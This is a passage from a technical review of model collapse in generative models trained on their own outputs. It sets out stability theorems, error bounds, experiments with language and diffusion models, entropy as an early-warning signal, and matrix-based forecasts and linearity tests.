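With unlimited data, the model θ\* that fits the real data best is a fixed point for every λ. It already fits the real examples as well as its family of models allows, and no model fits samples from θ\* better than θ\* itself. Stability requires more. Let ε be the distance between the outputs of θ\* and the real data, a the least curvature of the log-likelihood at θ\*, and L the rate at which the curvature can change between data points. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the loop converges to θ\* from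 nearby starts if

λ(1 + Lε/a) < 1/2.

The first model must therefore already be close to θ\*, the family must be able to fit the real data well, and at least two thirds of the data must be real. (In the paper's conclusion, the condition has 1 instead of 1/2.) Bertrand and colleagues left open whether so much real data is necessary.

For local stability with unlimited data, it is not. Differentiating the condition that defines the next model gives J = λ(H + λF)⁻¹F, where H is the curvature on real data and F the curvature on the model's own samples. F has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of J has the form λμ/(1 + λμ) with μ ≥ 0, which is below one for every finite λ. If the model can match the real data exactly, H equals F, and each round multiplies small errors by the synthetic share, λ/(1 + λ). This is also the rate for a linear loop that copies its training mix perfectly.

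With finite data, each round adds error. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if each round adds at most u and multiplies earlier errors by a factor ρ < 1, the total stays below about u/(1 − ρ), apart from a term that grows very slowly with the number of rounds. With ρ = 0.5, u/(1 − ρ) is 2u, twice the most that a single round can add.

They tested the theory with image generators on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and on 70,000 small photographs of faces. After each round, the current model generated as many images as the real set contained. They added a fraction λ of these to all the real images and continued training from the last checkpoint for the equivalent of 20 passes through the real data. Every model deteriorated when trained only on synthetic images. The diffusion model stayed stable at every λ up to 1 on CIFAR-10, but only for λ below about 0.5 on faces.

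The linearised loop with unlimited data is stable at λ = 1, so it cannot explain the instability on faces. One likely cause is that a diffusion model's sampler does not draw exactly from the distribution that training fits. Khelifa and colleagues showed that stopping the sampler early is enough to move the limit away from the real data, in which case θ\* is no longer a fixed point.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to several models that train on each other's outputs. A stochastic matrix W records which models supply each model's synthetic data, and each model has a factor β that bounds how strongly it amplifies disturbances in those data. Multiplying each row of W by that model's β gives a new matrix, and a fixed point is locally stable if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below one.

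For example, if two models train only on each other and have factors of 1.5 and 0.4, a disturbance shrinks to at most about 60% of its size each time it goes around the pair, even though the first model can amplify it. The result assumes that a fixed point exists, which Wei, Zhang and Zhang do not prove.

### Bounded error without convergence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, bound the damage without asking whether the loop settles. They assume that every model learns the distribution of its training data to within a total variation distance d, even in late rounds. If a share α of each training set is real, the damage accumulated after i rounds is then proportional to

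d × (1 − (1 − α)ⁱ)/α.

For α = 0.1, the factor is 6.5 after ten rounds and never exceeds 10. Without real data, it equals i after i rounds. The resulting bound with real data, ε/α, is the same as for the linear loop with fresh data, but its proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds however the rule depends on the current model. A loop that satisfies this bound could still cycle forever within that distance of the real data.

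Fu and colleagues also define a loop as recursively stable if replacing one example in the original real dataset only slightly changes the outputs after i rounds. They need this property because one original example influences many synthetic ones, so the examples in a mixed dataset are not independent. Their theorem combines recursive stability with the accumulated damage to bound the gap between a model's error on real data and its error on its training mix. This gap can be small even when both errors are large.

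For transformers, the architecture of most language models, they prove recursive stability when the model learns from examples in its prompt and the share of real data stays constant. With n examples, their upper bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth requires 10,000 times as many examples. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models (2026)* instead derives a minimum error per round for diffusion models and tracks it through later rounds.

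### The experiments that started the debate

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three sources of error. Finite samples lose rare outputs by chance. Limited expressiveness means the family of models cannot represent the data, as when one Gaussian has to fit two separate clusters. Approximation error comes from the training procedure and remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. If limited expressiveness is the only error, it does damage only in the first round, because the next model is trained on data from a model in the same family and can represent it exactly. Limited expressiveness and approximation error can each make P depend on p. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to a mixture of two datasets differs from the mixture of the two Gaussians fitted to them separately.

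Their main experiment fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. In each round, the latest model received every block of 64 tokens in the original dataset and predicted the next 64, and its predictions became the next training set. When no original text stayed in the training data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they added a random 10% of the original data in each round and trained for twice as long, performance degraded only slightly.

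By the ninth round, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had differently coloured tails. To rule out repetition as the cause, the researchers penalised repeated phrases, and perplexity was twice as high as in the original experiment.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even under almost ideal conditions. For models that copy their samples exactly, their proof is the absorption argument from the section on finite samples, but absorption can take far longer than the nine rounds in their experiment. The damage in the experiment also had other causes, including beam search.

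In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on photographs of faces and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting from scratch in every round. They compared loops that used no real data, the same real data in every round, and fresh real data in every round. MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", an analogy with mad cow disease.

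Without real data, unbiased sampling reduced both quality and variety, and the digits were illegible by the tenth round. Sampling that favoured typical images kept the digits legible but lost variety faster. Faint cross-hatched patterns in the faces became stronger from round to round, which suggests that the network is biased, because random sampling errors would not keep changing the images in the same way.

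Alemohammad and colleagues found that a fixed set of real data only delayed the decline, while enough fresh data made the loop converge to the same limit from any start. Bertrand and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fixed data. The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a stable loop that starts near the best model also gets worse at first. With ρ = 0.5, the accumulated error can rise from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88 times the error of one round before it levels off near 2. A few rounds of rising error are therefore consistent with either conclusion. A longer run is more informative, but only if nothing else in the experiment changes.

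### Plateaus and early warnings

Vats and colleagues ran their loops for longer, up to 100 rounds. They measured how far each round's images were from the previous round's images and from the original images. A retrained diffusion model that received class labels levelled off on both measures. An unconditional model, which receives no labels, was still drifting on both after 100 rounds.

One plausible explanation is that the labels supply information from outside the loop. If the developer requests the same number of images from each class in every round, the class shares cannot drift as they can in the unconditional loop. The plateau may also be followed by further slow change, as it was in the example with sticky plain and fanciful stories.

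A stable distribution can also be a poor one. On varied photographs, most objects became unrecognisable within five rounds, while the digit models kept producing recognisable but repetitive images. Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to how compressible the data are.

A loop can also lose variety while still scoring well on standard tests. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, repeatedly trained a language model on its own stories and tracked its entropy, the spread of its next-word predictions, on a fixed set of examples. Across five runs, entropy fell below half its original value in round four (median), while perplexity on real text reached five times its previous minimum in round six. The entropy drop came first in every run.

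The length of the warning depends on these thresholds, as GPT-2's results on Wikipedia text show:

| Round | Entropy | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 |

The entropy fell below half in round four, and perplexity first exceeded five times its minimum in round seven. If we counted a doubling of perplexity as failure, both signals would appear in round four. But the entropy was already falling in the first two rounds, while perplexity was still improving, so the fall in entropy was an early warning.

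Zhang also tried to repair the story model starting from different rounds. With 0.5% real data and a quarter of the usual training, the model reached a perplexity of 64 when the repair started from round two, 57 from round four and 124 from round eight. With 10% real data and full training, it reached between 37 and 41 from every round. This test used a single run, but it suggests that late repairs need more real data.

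An automatic controller, which reduced the synthetic share when the entropy fell, prevented the collapse. A constant synthetic share of 27%, the controller's own average, gave a slightly better final perplexity of 10.9, compared with 11.9 for the controller. The story experiment therefore supports using entropy as a warning signal more than it supports adaptive control.

### Forecasting six rounds from single rounds

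If the output chain is nonlinear, a matrix may still describe a model chain with coarser states. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) use this idea in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* to forecast whether a loop will lose a rare type of output.

The test data are points in a plane, most of them in a common cluster and a few in a rare one. Each round trains a new model from scratch on 128 points, some fresh and the rest generated by the previous model. Many settings add random noise to some of the synthetic points. A run fails if, after six rounds, the model gives the centre of the rare cluster less than half its true probability.

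The state is the number of training points in the rare region, from 0 to 128. For each of a range of counts, the researchers trained many models for one round and measured how often each model produced rare points. Combining these measurements with the chance variation in the next sample gives the probability of moving from any count to any other, which is a 129-by-129 stochastic matrix. Multiplying the starting distribution by this matrix six times, and then by the measured probability of failure at each count, gives the forecast. They fixed all forecasts before running the loops that tested them.

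For nine types of generative model, the forecast probability of failure differed from the observed one by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For a tenth, DDIM, a standard diffusion model whose sampler generates points without random steps, the average error was 16.4 points. The table compares DDIM with three of the nine.

| Model | Average forecast error (points) | Fall in the centre's share of the rare region, rounds 3 to 5 | Outliers on the rare side, round 6 |
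|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion, random steps) | 2.6 | 2% | 13.9% |
| DDIM, truncated sampler | 4.9 | 5% | 12.5% |
| Generative adversarial network | 5.7 | 6% | 18.3% |
| DDIM, standard sampler | 16.4 | 18% | 47.4% |

Standard DDIM produced more outliers each round, so the same count of rare points gave different transition probabilities in later rounds. The count was no longer a sufficient state, and a fixed matrix could not describe the loop. Truncating the sampler's output removed most of the outliers and reduced the error to 4.9 points.

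A more detailed state helped in a harder version of the task, with the clusters further apart. When the researchers also counted the points in the rare cluster's centre and in an inner region of it, one model's error fell from 6.7 to 0.9 points. But on images of clothing, adding the count of typical rare images raised the error from 3.4 to 5.3 points, because there were few one-round models for each combination of counts.

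The forecasts rely on data from beyond the first round. To make the training sets realistic, Zhang and colleagues used outputs saved from short pilot loops, including some from round five. A matrix measured only on models trained on real data might do worse, since it would miss the damage that accumulates later. The matrix is also specific to the procedure used to measure it. On the clothing images, a matrix measured without added noise predicted a 9% failure rate for a loop with noise, but the true rate was 35%.

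### Testing whether one matrix is enough

The most direct test compares the share of each output type that Pᵗ predicts with the share after t real rounds, for t = 2, 5 or 10. P can be estimated by sorting the outputs into k types, training for one round from at least k different starting mixtures, and solving for the matrix that turns each mixture into its result.

The linear model can be rejected when the fitted matrix has entries that aren't probabilities. For example, sharpening at T = 0.7 turns 70/30 into 77/23 and 30/70 into 23/77, and the only matrix that fits both results has rows (1.18, −0.18) and (−0.18, 1.18). With more starting mixtures than types, there may also be no matrix that fits all the results. If a matrix fits the first round but not later ones, the types may be too coarse, as they were for the rephrasing chains, and the remedy is to split them and fit again.

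Starting the loop from two very different distributions tests whether the rule depends on the current model, without estimating P. A fixed stochastic matrix never moves two loops further apart, so if their distance grows by more than repeated runs with the same start would explain, the rule must depend on the current model. The choice of types matters here too, because two starts can have the same share of plain stories but different kinds of them, and then drift apart even in a linear loop. Two loops that come together do not prove linearity, since any rule with δ + s below one also brings them together.

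Mixing the starting datasets gives a test of linearity that avoids the problem of coarse types. One loop starts from dataset X, one from dataset Y and one from an equal mixture of the two, all with the same dataset size and training recipe. If each round is linear, the third loop's share of any type must equal the average of the other two loops' shares in every round. This holds for any grouping of the outputs, because a group's share is a sum of probabilities. It also holds if the matrix changes on a fixed schedule or the developer adds the same share of fresh data to all three loops.

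For example, three loops start with 90% A, 50% A and an equal mixture of the two, 70% A. After one round of sharpening at T = 0.7, the first two have 96% and 50%. If the loop were linear, the third would have their average, 73%, but it has 77%. After five rounds, the first two average 75% and the third has 99%.

With real networks, each of the three loops needs several random seeds, because chance differences between training runs could hide a gap of four points. Similar starts are a weak test, since any smooth rule is nearly linear over a short distance. The most informative mixtures have one type that is common in X and so rare in Y that the network may fail to learn it.
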